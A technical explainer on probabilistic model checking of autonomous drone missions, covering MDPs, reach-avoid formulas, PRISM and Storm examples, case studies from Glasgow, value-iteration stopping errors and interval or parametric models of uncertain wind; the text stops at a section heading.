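# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous drones whose dynamics are only partly known: what it can and cannot guarantee

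## What does a probabilistic model checker prove about a drone mission?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave as required, given a mathematical model that includes chance. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and writes the requirement in a formal logic. A program then works through the whole model and computes the probability that the requirement is met. The first algorithms date from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted proofs about programs that make random choices. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, sorted about 400 published applications, including network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. They found that researchers used to check finished designs but now often have the program compute the controller as well. Such controllers have steered mobile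 robots through offices and care homes, and in a sea trial they retrieved data from underwater sensors better than hand-designed controllers did.

The usual question about a drone is how likely it is to reach its destination without hitting anything. A probabilistic model checker proves the answer for a model of the drone. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) states that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". So it matters a good deal which parts of the drone the model includes.

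### Which part of the drone the model covers

An autonomous drone has two layers of control. The flight controller adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep the aircraft level and on course. Above it, the mission-level controller chooses manoeuvres and routes, deciding where to search, when to pick something up, and when the battery is low enough that the drone should return home.

The simulated quadrotor in *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) has separate mission-level and flight controllers. It searches a small laboratory for objects and carries them to a drop site. The mission-level controller has 17 modes, such as "Search", "Grasp" and "Emergency land". In "Transport" mode, it sends the drop site's coordinates to the flight controller, which works out what the four rotors must do to get there. The model used for checking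 keeps the modes but omits nearly all the detail beneath them. It leaves out height and reduces the flight controller to a few numbers. During the search, the drone moves one grid square per second, uses one unit of battery per second, and has a 0.00018 chance each second of an actuator failure.

Most drone studies that use these tools verify the mission-level controller in this sense, because modes and grid squares are finite, while position, speed and tilt vary continuously and give infinitely many states. Even finite models grow quickly. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) models a drone inspecting a wind farm, along with its grid, environment and battery, and the combined model has roughly 100,000 states. Every individual action in that model has a failure probability of zero, because the paper is about the drone running out of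 battery.

A proof at this level assumes that the numbers for the lower layer are correct. It can also miss faults that arise between layers. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose path planner, emergency braking and steering limit were each simple enough alone. Together they could leave the car stuttering in the middle of an intersection, because braking in a sharp turn tightened the steering limit, which took the car further off its path.

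### States, actions and policies

The standard model for a drone that makes choices in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines it as a finite set of states S with one initial state, a finite set of actions A, a transition function δ, and labels such as "goal" or "crashed" on some of the states. If action a is available in state s, δ(s,a)(s′) is the probability that taking it leads to state s′. In the paper's example, a robot that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

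These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Anything from the past that affects the future, such as battery charge or elapsed time, must therefore be part of the state, which is one reason a modest mission can need 100,000 states.

The MDP does not specify which action the drone takes. A policy, which many papers call a "strategy", is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every state has a single probability distribution over its successors. The flight then has a single probability of meeting the requirement, called the mission success probability.

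A policy may use memory of the past or choose actions at random. Neither helps when the task is only to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, because some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is already optimal. A task such as "visit A, then B" does need memory.

All this assumes that the drone knows which state it is in. If its sensors cannot distinguish two states, the mission has to be modelled as a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a version of their grid in which the robot cannot tell two cells apart. Every policy without memory then has zero chance of reaching the goal safely, but a policy that goes east twice and then south has a reasonable chance. For missions without a time limit, no algorithm can compute the exact answer in every case, so the tools return upper and lower bounds.

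### From an English requirement to a formula

Take the sentence "the drone shall reach its goal without hitting an obstacle, with probability at least 0.85". This is a reach-avoid specification, and in the logic that the tools read it becomes:

P≥0.85 [ ¬crashed U goal ]

P is the probability that the expression in square brackets holds, and ≥0.85 means that this probability must be at least 0.85. "Crashed" and "goal" are labels on states, and ¬ means "not". U means "until", which requires the right-hand side to come true at some point and the left-hand side to hold at every step before that. Writing U≤20 would add a deadline of 20 steps. F and G are common abbreviations for "eventually" and "always". If a question mark replaces the bound, as in Pmax=?, the model checker computes the maximum probability instead of checking it against a bound.

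A model checker can also compute expected totals, such as battery use. The modeller attaches a number to each state or action, for instance one unit of battery per move, and the operator R stands for the expected total, which is the average over all possible flights weighted by their probability. By convention, the expected total for reaching the goal is infinite whenever there is some chance of never reaching it. For a drone that may crash, it makes more sense to ask for the expected total until the drone either reaches the goal or crashes.

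Longer requirements produce formulas that few engineers would want to write by hand. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended FRET, a requirements tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, to do the job. The engineer types a sentence in restricted English with fixed slots for condition, probability and timing, and the tool returns the formula. One example comes from a taxi, take-off and landing system at the aerospace company RTX. Whenever something intrudes on the runway, the detector must notice it within 10 time steps with probability above 0.9999. With the variable names simplified, the result is:

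P≥1 [ G ( intrusion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ]

Mavridou and colleagues considered putting the probability in front of the whole sentence, instead of at the inner P, and rejected it. If intrusions are rare, the statement "if there is an intrusion, it is detected" is true of most flights even when the detector never works, so such a detector would pass.

The extended tool could express 334 of the 391 collected requirements, including all 21 from RTX. Most of the other 57 involved time limits or nested conditions that FRET does not handle, such as an event occurring between 0.5 and 2 time units.

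Automatic translation prevents mistakes in writing the logic, but the engineer still has to make sure that the sentence's formal meaning is the intended one. FRET translates "before" with a weaker operator than U, so a flight also satisfies the requirement if neither event ever happens. A drone that hovers forever therefore satisfies the requirement to reach its goal "before crashing", even though it violates ¬crashed U goal.

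### PRISM and Storm, and two routes worked by hand

Most of this work uses two free programs, PRISM and Storm. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker created PRISM, mainly at the universities of Birmingham and Oxford. It was first released in 2001 and reached version 4.10 in January 2026. Storm began at RWTH Aachen University in 2012, became open source in 2017 and reached version 1.13.0 in May 2026. Storm also reads models written in PRISM's language, so a team can check the same drone model with both.

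What goes in is a model and a property. Suppose a drone can take a short route of two cells, each with a 0.1 chance that wind blows it into an obstacle, or a long route of four cells with a 0.03 chance each. In PRISM's language the whole problem looks like this:

```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..6] init 0;      // 0 = start, 5 = goal, 6 = crashed
  [short] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1)  + 0.1:(s'=6);
  [fly]   s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=5)  + 0.1:(s'=6);
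  [long]  s=0 -> 0.97:(s'=2) + 0.03:(s'=6);
  [fly]   s=2 -> 0.97:(s'=3) + 0.03:(s'=6);
  [fly]   s=3 -> 0.97:(s'=4) + 0.03:(s'=6);
  [fly]   s=4 -> 0.97:(s'=5) + 0.03:(s'=6);
  [done]  s>=5 -> true;
endmodule
label "goal" = (s=5);
label "crashed" = (s=6);
```

Each line gives an action, the state in which it is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities. To find the best achievable success probability, the program solves one equation per state. Write p(s) for the best probability of success starting from s. Then p(goal) = 1, p(crashed) = 0, and for every other state

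p(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s,a)(s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The easiest way to calculate this by hand is to work backwards from the goal. On the short route, the last cell has value 0.9 and the cell before it has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On the long route, the values are 0.97, 0.941, 0.913 and finally 0.885. The drone can choose either route at the start, so p(start) is the larger of 0.81 and 0.885, and the best policy is to take the long route. On a large model, the tools usually use value iteration, which repeats the same update until the values settle and leaves a small numerical error.

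Different queries on this one model give different kinds of answer. The last row counts one unit of battery per cell flown.

| Query | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax=? [ ¬crashed U goal ] | How well does the best policy do? | 0.885 |
| Pmin=? [ ¬crashed U goal ] | How badly does the worst policy do? | 0.81 |
| P≥0.8 [ ¬crashed U goal ] | Does every policy reach 0.8? | yes |
| P≥0.85 [ ¬crashed U goal ] | Does every policy reach 0.85? | no |
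| Rmin=? [ F (goal or crashed) ] | What is the lowest expected battery use? | 1.9 |

The answer in the fourth row is "no" because verification of an MDP covers every policy, including the worst one, which takes the short route and does not reach 0.85. A designer who is free to choose the actions only needs to find one policy that reaches 0.85, such as taking the long route. This problem is called synthesis. In drone work, the mission-level controller often already exists. Its rules then fix every choice, so the model is a Markov chain and the best and worst values are the same.

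In the battery row, the short route uses 1.9 units on average rather than 2 because a tenth of the flights crash in the first cell and use no more battery. A query that only minimizes expected battery use will select this riskier route, so designers tend to combine it with a lower bound on the success probability.

A probabilistic model checker returns "yes", "no" or a number, unless it runs out of time or memory first, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) note in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. When it finishes, the result accounts for every possible flight in the model, including the very rare ones. A simulation covers only the flights it samples; Ireland and colleagues ran 2,000.

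### A hand-written policy and the computed one

The PRISM tutorial *Autonomous drone* has a slightly richer example. The grid is five cells wide and six high. The drone starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the top left corner, and three obstacle cells lie just to the right of the direct path between them. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.7. Wind can interfere in three ways, each with probability 0.1. Two push the drone off course, and the third leaves it where it is.

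The tutorial supplies a hand-written policy, which it calls "maybe not entirely sensible", that flies the drone up in the first two columns and left from anywhere further right. It leaves the success probability as an exercise. Solving the equations gives about 0.59. About 0.20 of the flights hit an obstacle, as one would expect from the wind. The remaining 0.21 get stuck in the top row, one cell to the right of the goal, because the policy's only move there is up and there is no row above. This is a bug in the mission logic, and the model checker shows how often it strands the drone. The result also depends heavily on the choice of operator. With FRET's weaker "before", the same policy would score 0.80, because the stranded flights would count as successes.

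The drone does far better when it can choose its moves freely. The best policy that begins by flying straight up succeeds with probability 0.89. The best policy overall succeeds with probability 0.97. It flies right along the bottom row, rounds the obstacles on the far side and comes back across the top. In still air this route takes 13 moves, compared with 5 for the direct path. The model has no penalty for the extra distance, so the 0.97 does not account for whether a real battery would last.

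### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

Every number so far is correct only if the wind probabilities are right. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) lists this as the method's main caveat and distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world itself, such as whether a gust comes. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world, such as not knowing how often gusts come.

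More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The next toss of a fair coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the coin lands heads half the time and no amount of study will improve the prediction. If a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed and nobody knows which, the odds of heads also look even before the first toss, but this uncertainty is epistemic, and one toss removes it.

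An ordinary MDP represents only the first kind. The 0.03 in the long route describes chance, and the model doesn't record how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose it came from 100 passes through such cells with three accidents. If the true risk were 0.05, three or fewer accidents would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the data can hardly rule it out. At 0.05, the long route succeeds with probability 0.815, barely ahead of the short one. Just above 0.051, the short route becomes the better choice, although the program proved the long one optimal.

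The tutorial's drone has the same weakness, and it is more awkward here because the wind is least known along the 0.97 detour. A setting in the model, which was zero in the calculations above, widens each wind probability into a range, and the range grows towards the right-hand edge of the grid, where the detour goes.

One response is to treat the model as drawn at random. Suppose the wind changes from day to day, and building work has closed the short route. Each day then has its own MDP with its own risk per cell. On a day when that risk is 0.03, the mission success probability is 0.885. A day meets the 0.85 requirement if its risk per cell is at most a little under 0.04. The satisfaction probability, perhaps 0.9, is the probability that a randomly drawn day meets the requirement, whereas 0.885 is the probability that a flight succeeds on one particular day.

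Researchers cannot observe the satisfaction probability directly, so they sample some days, check each one, and derive a lower bound, say 0.8. If the sampled days were unusually calm, the bound could be too high. Confidence, written 1−δ, is the probability that a randomly drawn sample yields a correct bound.

A combined claim might be that, with confidence 0.99, the drone has a success probability of at least 0.85 on at least 80% of days. Sampling more days can raise the confidence to 0.9999, but it doesn't make a flight on one of the other days any safer. The claim is still true if the risk per cell on such a day is 0.2, which gives the long route a success probability of 0.41.

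## What have models of whole missions shown, and how exact are the computed numbers?

Researchers at the University of Glasgow, with colleagues in Sheffield and later St Andrews, spent several years on the search-and-retrieve drone described above. They first checked a complete mission with a fixed controller, then used PRISM to compute better policies, and finally put one of those policies back into their simulator to see whether it helped.

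### Building a mission model from small simulations

Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016) report in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* that 10,000 missions take more than two weeks to run in their detailed simulator, which includes rotor dynamics, a camera and a gripper. So they simulated short pieces of the mission separately, such as moving into position above an object. Each small simulation gave the time and battery charge that one action uses, and the PRISM model treats that action as a single step that uses those amounts.

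The model has four modules. One holds the controller's current mode, one the drone's position, one the objects still to be found, and one the clock, battery and actuators. Commands with the same label in square brackets happen together. During the search, for example, two of the modules contribute commands like these, simplified from the code that Ireland and colleagues published:

```
// Movement: one square to the right
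[srch] posx<Xcoord & !FOUND -> (posx'=posx+1);
// Time/Battery/Actuator: one second, one unit of battery
[srch] c=0 & b>Blow -> 0.99982:(t'=t+1)&(b'=b-1) + 0.00018:(c'=1);
```

The second command applies only while the actuators work (c=0) and the battery is above its warning level. An action that lasts t seconds uses t units of battery and ends in an actuator failure with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00018)^t, which is about 0.011 for a one-minute action.

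Each module is simple, but the state has to record the variables of all of them. The 17 modes, 28 grid squares and 900 seconds alone give about 430,000 combinations, before counting the battery level, the remaining objects and the place where the search was interrupted. For a mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model of Hoffmann and colleagues had 116,191,709 states. PRISM built it in about eight minutes on a computer with 16 GB of memory and took between five and fourteen minutes to check each property.

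The probability of mission success was between 0.6787 and 0.7610. Most failures were missed objects, with a probability between 0.1808 and 0.2617. Emergency landings had a probability of about 0.06, and running out of time hardly ever happened. A designer could conclude that a better search pattern would help more than better actuators.

### Why the answer is a range

The range comes from rounding, not from the controller, whose rules leave no choices open. PRISM's clock counts whole seconds, but gripping an object takes 0.01 seconds in the simulator. The model can round this down to zero or up to one second, which is a hundred times too long.

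Whenever the drone grips something, the model leaves open whether zero seconds or one second passes. This is a sensible way to round, because a whole-second clock running alongside the simulated flight would also advance by zero or one. These open choices make the model a Markov decision process (MDP), and PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of success over all possible ways to resolve them.

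The extremes include flights that could never happen. In some of them, the drone repeats zero-second actions while the mission clock stands still. Ireland and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their own ranges, for a version with two objects, are so wide:

| Quantity | PRISM's range | Average of 2,000 simulated missions |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Actuator fault | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
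| Mission time (seconds) | 101.3 to 223.7 | 137.2 |

All three simulated values fall inside the ranges. This is encouraging but not a strict test, since a simulator with a success rate of 0.70 would also have passed. Neither paper proves that the PRISM model correctly represents the simulator, which both leave to future work.

The ranges also cover nothing except rounding. They do not allow for errors in the fault rates, which are single numbers.

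### Letting PRISM choose the policy

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues used PRISM to compute some of the controller's decisions, starting with when to recharge. The original controller returns to base only when the battery falls below a threshold. PRISM's policy, which minimizes expected mission time, recharges when the drone is near the base. Across six layouts of base, drop site and objects, this cut the expected time by between 39% and 60% and raised the probability of success from about 0.95 to about 0.98.

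To do this, the team had to remove the open choices about timing. A solver that looks for the fastest mission makes every open choice in the model, so it would also have picked the shortest duration for every action. A stochastic game would separate the drone's decisions from the timing by assigning the timing to a second player that represents the surroundings, but the available tools for games could not handle models of this size.

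Next the team used PRISM to choose the search path, but if the model contains the objects' positions, the best policy is to fly straight to them. A partially observable MDP would hide the positions, but PRISM's prototype solver for such models did not scale. The team's model instead records which squares the drone has searched. If k objects are left and n squares are unsearched, the next new square contains an object with probability k/n.

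This workaround adds a yes-or-no variable for every square, so each extra square can double the number of states. Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, give these figures for one drone looking for one object:

| Grid | States | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 3,478 | 0.036 |
| 4×4 | 403,298 | 1.2 |
| 5×4 | 5,332,892 | 15 |
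| 6×4 | 64,541,199 | 197 |

A second drone shortens the expected search on the 5×4 grid of half-metre squares from 29.2 to 20.4 time steps, but the model grows from 5 million states to 293 million. The largest model in the paper, for the same grid, also lets the two drones wait at the base. It has 1.2 billion states, and PRISM took more than ten hours to solve it.

### What happened when a computed policy went back into the simulator

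Fraser and colleagues tested one of these policies on a 5×5 grid with three objects. Whenever the simulated drone had to decide where to search next, the program rounded its position and battery level to the nearest state of the model and looked up the action PRISM had computed for that state. The full table had about 400 million entries, but the team kept only those for the roughly 4,000 states that the drone can reach in the model when it follows the policy.

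But the simulator included faults that the model left out. In 332 of 4,000 simulated missions, the drone reached a state that had no entry in the table, and the team counted these missions as failures. Compared with the old fixed search pattern, the average mission time fell from 178.4 to 139.1 seconds and battery use fell by a quarter, but the success rate fell from 69.7% to 63.3%.

Most of that loss comes from the missing entries. Among the 3,668 missions that stayed within the table, 69% succeeded, about the same as with the fixed pattern. The team also tried a version in which the drone returns to the fixed pattern when it finds no entry. The paper gives a success rate of 63.3% for this version, which looks like an error. The listed causes of failure add up to only 32.8%, and 47% of the 332 missions that reached a missing entry succeeded after the switch. Both figures imply a success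 rate of about 67.2%, still slightly below that of the fixed pattern.

The policy minimized expected mission time assuming no faults, which was the objective given to PRISM. On a 10×10 grid, where the team reused mirrored versions of the same policy in each quarter, missions were again faster (381 seconds instead of 532) but succeeded less often (58.2% instead of 63.5%). These comparisons were all made in simulation and only against a simple search pattern.

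### Flight plans over a crowd

State-space growth can also make an exact answer impossible to compute. PIXIEL, a company whose drones perform alongside actors at the French theme park Puy du Fou, worked with researchers to study the probability that a drone strays from its flight plan towards people. Their model divides the surroundings into five zones by distance from the planned path, and most people may stand only in the outermost one. The main danger is a wrong position estimate. If a drone is on course but its sensors place it too far left, the flight controller steers it right, possibly into a forbidden zone.

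PRISM could check a first version, in which the probabilities of different position errors were fixed numbers. The researchers then replaced these numbers with unknowns, so that one result would apply to any combination of sensors. PRISM had not finished after two hours, and PARAM, a tool made for models with unknowns, also failed. The model tracked position with real-valued variables and needed many intermediate calculations.

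The researchers therefore switched to statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from randomly simulated flights. They simulated the flights using arbitrary probabilities and weighted each flight by how likely it would be under the real probabilities. Because the weights are formulas in the unknowns, the result is also a formula, and an engineer can insert the values for a particular sensor or the day's wind. Simulating 10,000 flights took 28 seconds without wind and 190 seconds with it.

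However, the answer is then an estimate with sampling error. Even without that error, the study's probabilities would be a poor guide to real shows. To make accidents frequent, the researchers placed the forbidden zones 8 metres from the path and allowed position errors of up to 10 metres.

### How value iteration can stop too early

An exhaustive check has no sampling error, but value iteration leaves a numerical error, and that error is not always small. The method works as follows:

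1. Give the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. Compute a new value for each state from the current values of its successors, using the equation for p(s) given earlier.
3. Stop if no value has changed by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

After n rounds, each value is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps. In the earlier example with two routes, the start's value is 0.81 after two rounds, because the short route takes two steps. After four rounds it is 0.885, because the long route then counts too. The fifth round changes nothing, so the method stops with the right answer.

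The trouble starts when a drone can stay undecided for a long time. Suppose a hovering drone reaches its base each second with probability 10⁻⁷, crashes with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise keeps hovering. Both outcomes are equally likely, so it reaches the base with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts from x = 0 and repeats the update

x ← 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2×10⁻⁷) · x.

The first round raises x from 0 to 10⁻⁷. If the method is set to stop when the change is below 10⁻⁶, it stops after this round and returns a success probability of almost zero.

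A relative test, which divides the change by the value, gets closer but is still wrong, stopping at x = 0.083 after about 912,000 rounds. The test measures how slowly the value is changing, and a slowly changing value may still be far from the correct one. A tolerance a hundred times stricter gives 0.476.

This drone would hover for 58 days on average, which no battery allows, but the problem can also occur without tiny probabilities. Suppose a drone enters one of two corridors at random and must then pass 19 gates in a row. At each gate, it is equally likely to pass or be blown back to the start. One corridor ends at the base and the other in a crash, so the probability of reaching the base is again 0.5. The chance of reaching it in the first 20 moves is 2⁻²⁰, or just under 10⁻⁶, and the absolute test stops the computation after round 20 with that value.

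*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, by Haddad and Monmege, lists the lack of a stopping rule with a guaranteed error bound as one of value iteration's open issues. They first drew attention to it in 2014, after tools had relied on the simple test for about a decade. The simple test happens to be accurate enough on most case studies, as *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes, but researchers have since found wrong results in benchmarks and real applications as well.

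The Glasgow results are probably not among them, because the mission clock runs out after at most 900 seconds, which leaves little time for a drone's outcome to stay undecided. An error in the sixth decimal place would also hardly matter when rounding already makes the range 0.08 wide.

### Getting a number with a guaranteed error

Haddad and Monmege's remedy is interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below, and the other starts from 1 and approaches it from above. The true value always lies between them, so the method can safely stop once the gap is small enough. For the hovering drone, the gap falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 69 million rounds.

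The upper run can get stuck if the drone can hover forever. With an extra action "stay here", the equation for the hovering state becomes x = max(x, …), and x = 1 satisfies it even if the drone never leaves that state. The method therefore first merges states between which the drone could circulate forever.

Two later methods need less work in many cases. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) tracks how many flights have reached the goal and how many are still undecided. After one second, 2×10⁻⁷ of the hovering drone's flights have ended, half of them at the base. The remaining flights are back in the same situation, so they must eventually split in the same way, and the method finds the answer after one round. In a model with many states, the split differs from state to state, and the lowest and highest splits give a lower and an upper bound.

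*Optimistic Value Iteration* runs the ordinary method first, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. It tests the guess by applying the update to it and checking whether any value goes up. For the hovering drone, a guess of 0.6 falls to 0.59999998, which proves that the true value is at most 0.6. A guess of 0.084, just above the wrong answer, rises to 0.08400008, so the method rejects it and continues iterating. If many guesses fail, this can take longer than interval iteration.

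| Method | Rounds for the hovering drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute test, 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Relative test, 10⁻⁶ | 912,000 | 0.083 |
| Relative test, 10⁻⁸ | 15 million | 0.476 |
| Interval iteration, gap 10⁻⁶ | 69 million | 0.5 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |

All of these methods normally use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 digits. A computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so a failure with probability 10⁻¹⁷ can disappear from the model. Small errors also matter when a requirement nests one probability inside another, as the runway requirement from RTX does. If the detection probability is very close to the 0.9999 threshold, a tiny error can change the inner answer from "yes" to "no" and the outer probability from 1 to a much lower value.

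Exact arithmetic avoids this by calculating with fractions. Storm's *Troubleshooting* page recommends the `--exact` option for models with very small probabilities but warns that it can take much longer. Linear programming, which solves all the equations together instead of in rounds, can also give exact answers. However, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. The Glasgow model had 116 million states.

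### Checking the checker

Even a sound method can give wrong answers if the program that implements it has a bug. One protection is a certificate, extra output that lets a much simpler program confirm the result. The test of 0.6 above is a certificate for an upper bound, because anyone can repeat it with one multiplication and one addition per possible next state. Lower bounds also need evidence that the drone makes progress towards the goal, because otherwise the action "stay here" would again make a value of 1 look correct.

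*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops this idea for both probabilities and expected totals. It extends Storm to produce the certificates and presents a checker, proved correct by computer, that was used to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. An older type, the Farkas certificate, comes from linear programming and confirms only that the probability from the initial state meets a given bound. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts it to cover all states and also treats missions with several requirements at once.

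The other protection is to prove the solver correct. Kohlen and colleagues (2025) did this for interval iteration, including floating-point rounding. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) did it for a method that improves a policy step by step, and added verified software that checks solutions from linear programming. Researchers are also still working on speed, and *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tries to reduce the number of rounds by guessing some of the values.

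Little of this is on by default. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* page lists ordinary value iteration with a relative test of 10⁻⁶ as the default for MDPs, and interval iteration as an option. Storm's default is also a variant of value iteration, and its `--precision` option sets the tolerance. As a further safeguard, PRISM reports an error if the test has not been met after 10,000 rounds. For the hovering drone, that error would appear long before the test is met, and a user who raised the limit to avoid it would get 0.083.

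## How can a model say that its probabilities are only partly known?

Even an exact solver takes the gust probabilities in a model as given. Engineers who know these probabilities only roughly can replace each one with a range, which gives an interval MDP, or with a formula containing an unknown such as the wind strength, which gives a parametric MDP.

### Ranges in place of numbers

An interval MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. It represents all the MDPs whose probabilities lie within those bounds and add up to one for each action. The bounds are often confidence intervals calculated from flight data.

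In the earlier example, suppose the gust risk of 0.1 in each of the short route's two cells is known to within ±0.02. The risk of 0.03 in each of the long route's four cells, in a part of town where nobody has flown much, is known only to within ±0.05. In PRISM's language, the first step of each route becomes:

```
[short] s=0 -> [0.88,0.92]:(s'=1)   + [0.08,0.12]:(s'=6);
[long]  s=0 -> [0.92,0.9999]:(s'=2) + [0.0001,0.08]:(s'=6);
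```

The long route's risk cannot be negative, so the lower end of its range is set just above zero, at 0.0001. The range excludes zero because the standard algorithms assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions, and a risk of exactly zero would remove one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain this assumption in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

The robust value of a policy is its mission success probability under the worst model in the set. It is 0.88² ≈ 0.774 for the short route and 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.716 for the long route, so the short route is better by this measure. The central estimates favoured the long route, at 0.885 against 0.81. The long route would also have had the higher robust value if its margin had been no more than about ±0.03.

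### The worst case inside a single step

To find the best robust value in a larger model, the solver changes one thing in the equation for p(s):

p(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) · p(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of probability distributions that the ranges allow for action a in state s. The drone picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, and an imaginary opponent, called "nature", then picks the worst distribution from that set. Robust value iteration repeats this update until the values settle.

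The inner minimum looks like an optimization problem of its own, but for ranges it only takes sorting. Suilen and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Give every possible next state its lower bound. The probability still to be handed out is the budget.
2. Sort the next states from the lowest value to the highest.
3. Go down the list and raise each one to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

In PRISM's drone tutorial, for example, each of the three wind disturbances in the 5×6 grid described earlier has a probability of 0.1 ± x·e, where x is the column number and e controls how much is unknown. With e = 0.02, each disturbance in the first column has a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and the intended move succeeds with probability between 0.64 and 0.76.

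Suppose the drone is in the first column, one row below the first obstacle, and flies up. If it gets past the obstacle, it can reach the goal with certainty. A push to the right hits the obstacle. A push to the left does no harm, because the grid ends there and the drone still moves up. The lower bounds add up to 0.88, which leaves a budget of 0.12:

| Outcome | Value | Range | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
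| Pushed right, crashes | 0 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Stays where it is | 0.864 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pushed left, still moves up | 1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Moves up as intended | 1 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.68 |

The new value is 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.864 ≈ 0.864, the same as the value listed for staying, so the iteration has converged.

### How much ignorance the detour can bear

Because the ranges widen with x, a larger e hurts the detour more than the direct path. The tutorial asks at what value of e the drone should give up the detour and fly straight up, but leaves the answer as an exercise. Solving the robust equations for a few settings gives:

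| e | Each disturbance, first column | Each disturbance, last column | Robust value, straight up | Robust value, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

(The zeros stand for 0.0001.) The two values cross at about e = 0.035. At that value, the model allows an intended move at the right-hand edge to succeed less than a fifth of the time. The detour tolerates this much uncertainty because most of its cells have no obstacle next to them, so a push there usually only delays the drone.

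If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as these values, even if the wind changes during the flight. Suilen and colleagues report that, for ranges like these and the usual objectives, the guarantee is the same whether the probabilities for a cell stay fixed or can change at every visit.

### One unknown in several places

This model also allows the wind to push strongly to the right in one cell and strongly to the left in the next, which real wind does not do when both cells have the same weather.

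This freedom is called rectangularity. A set of models is rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another, so every combination of local choices is also a model in the set. Interval MDPs always have this property. It is named after the rectangle that two quantities fill when they vary independently within their ranges. If the quantities are linked, they may trace only a line through that rectangle.

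The assumption can make the lower bound looser than necessary. Suppose that one unknown p, between 0.4 and 0.6, governs two cells. The drone survives the first with probability p and the second with probability 1−p, perhaps because a wind that helps in one street hinders in the next. It survives both with probability p(1−p), which is lowest, at 0.24, when p is 0.4 or 0.6. In an interval MDP, each cell has its own survival probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so the worst case is 0.4 in both cells, which gives 0.16. This is still a valid lower bound, but no value of p in the range produces it.

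A parametric MDP can link unknown probabilities by using the same symbol on several transitions. Suppose the wind strength w gives the long route a risk of w per cell and the short route a risk of 0.04 + 2w per cell, so that w = 0.03 gives the original figures. The long route then succeeds with probability (1−w)⁴ and the short route with probability (0.96−2w)². The long route is more likely to succeed for every w from 0 to 0.48, because (1−w)² = 1 − 2w + w² is always more than 0.96 − 2w. An engineer can therefore choose the long route without knowing where w lies in that range. Separate risk ranges for the two routes would not be enough to show this, because they would also allow a calm short route next to a windy long one.

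In an intermediate case called s-rectangularity, the actions available in one state may share an unknown parameter, but different states may not. Suppose a drone at a fork survives the left exit with probability p and the right exit with probability 1−p, where p is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it always takes the same exit, its worst-case probability of survival is 0.1. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it survives with probability 0.5 for every p, provided that p is fixed before the coin lands. In ordinary and interval MDPs, the drone can always do its best without randomizing.

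### Why shared unknowns make the problem hard

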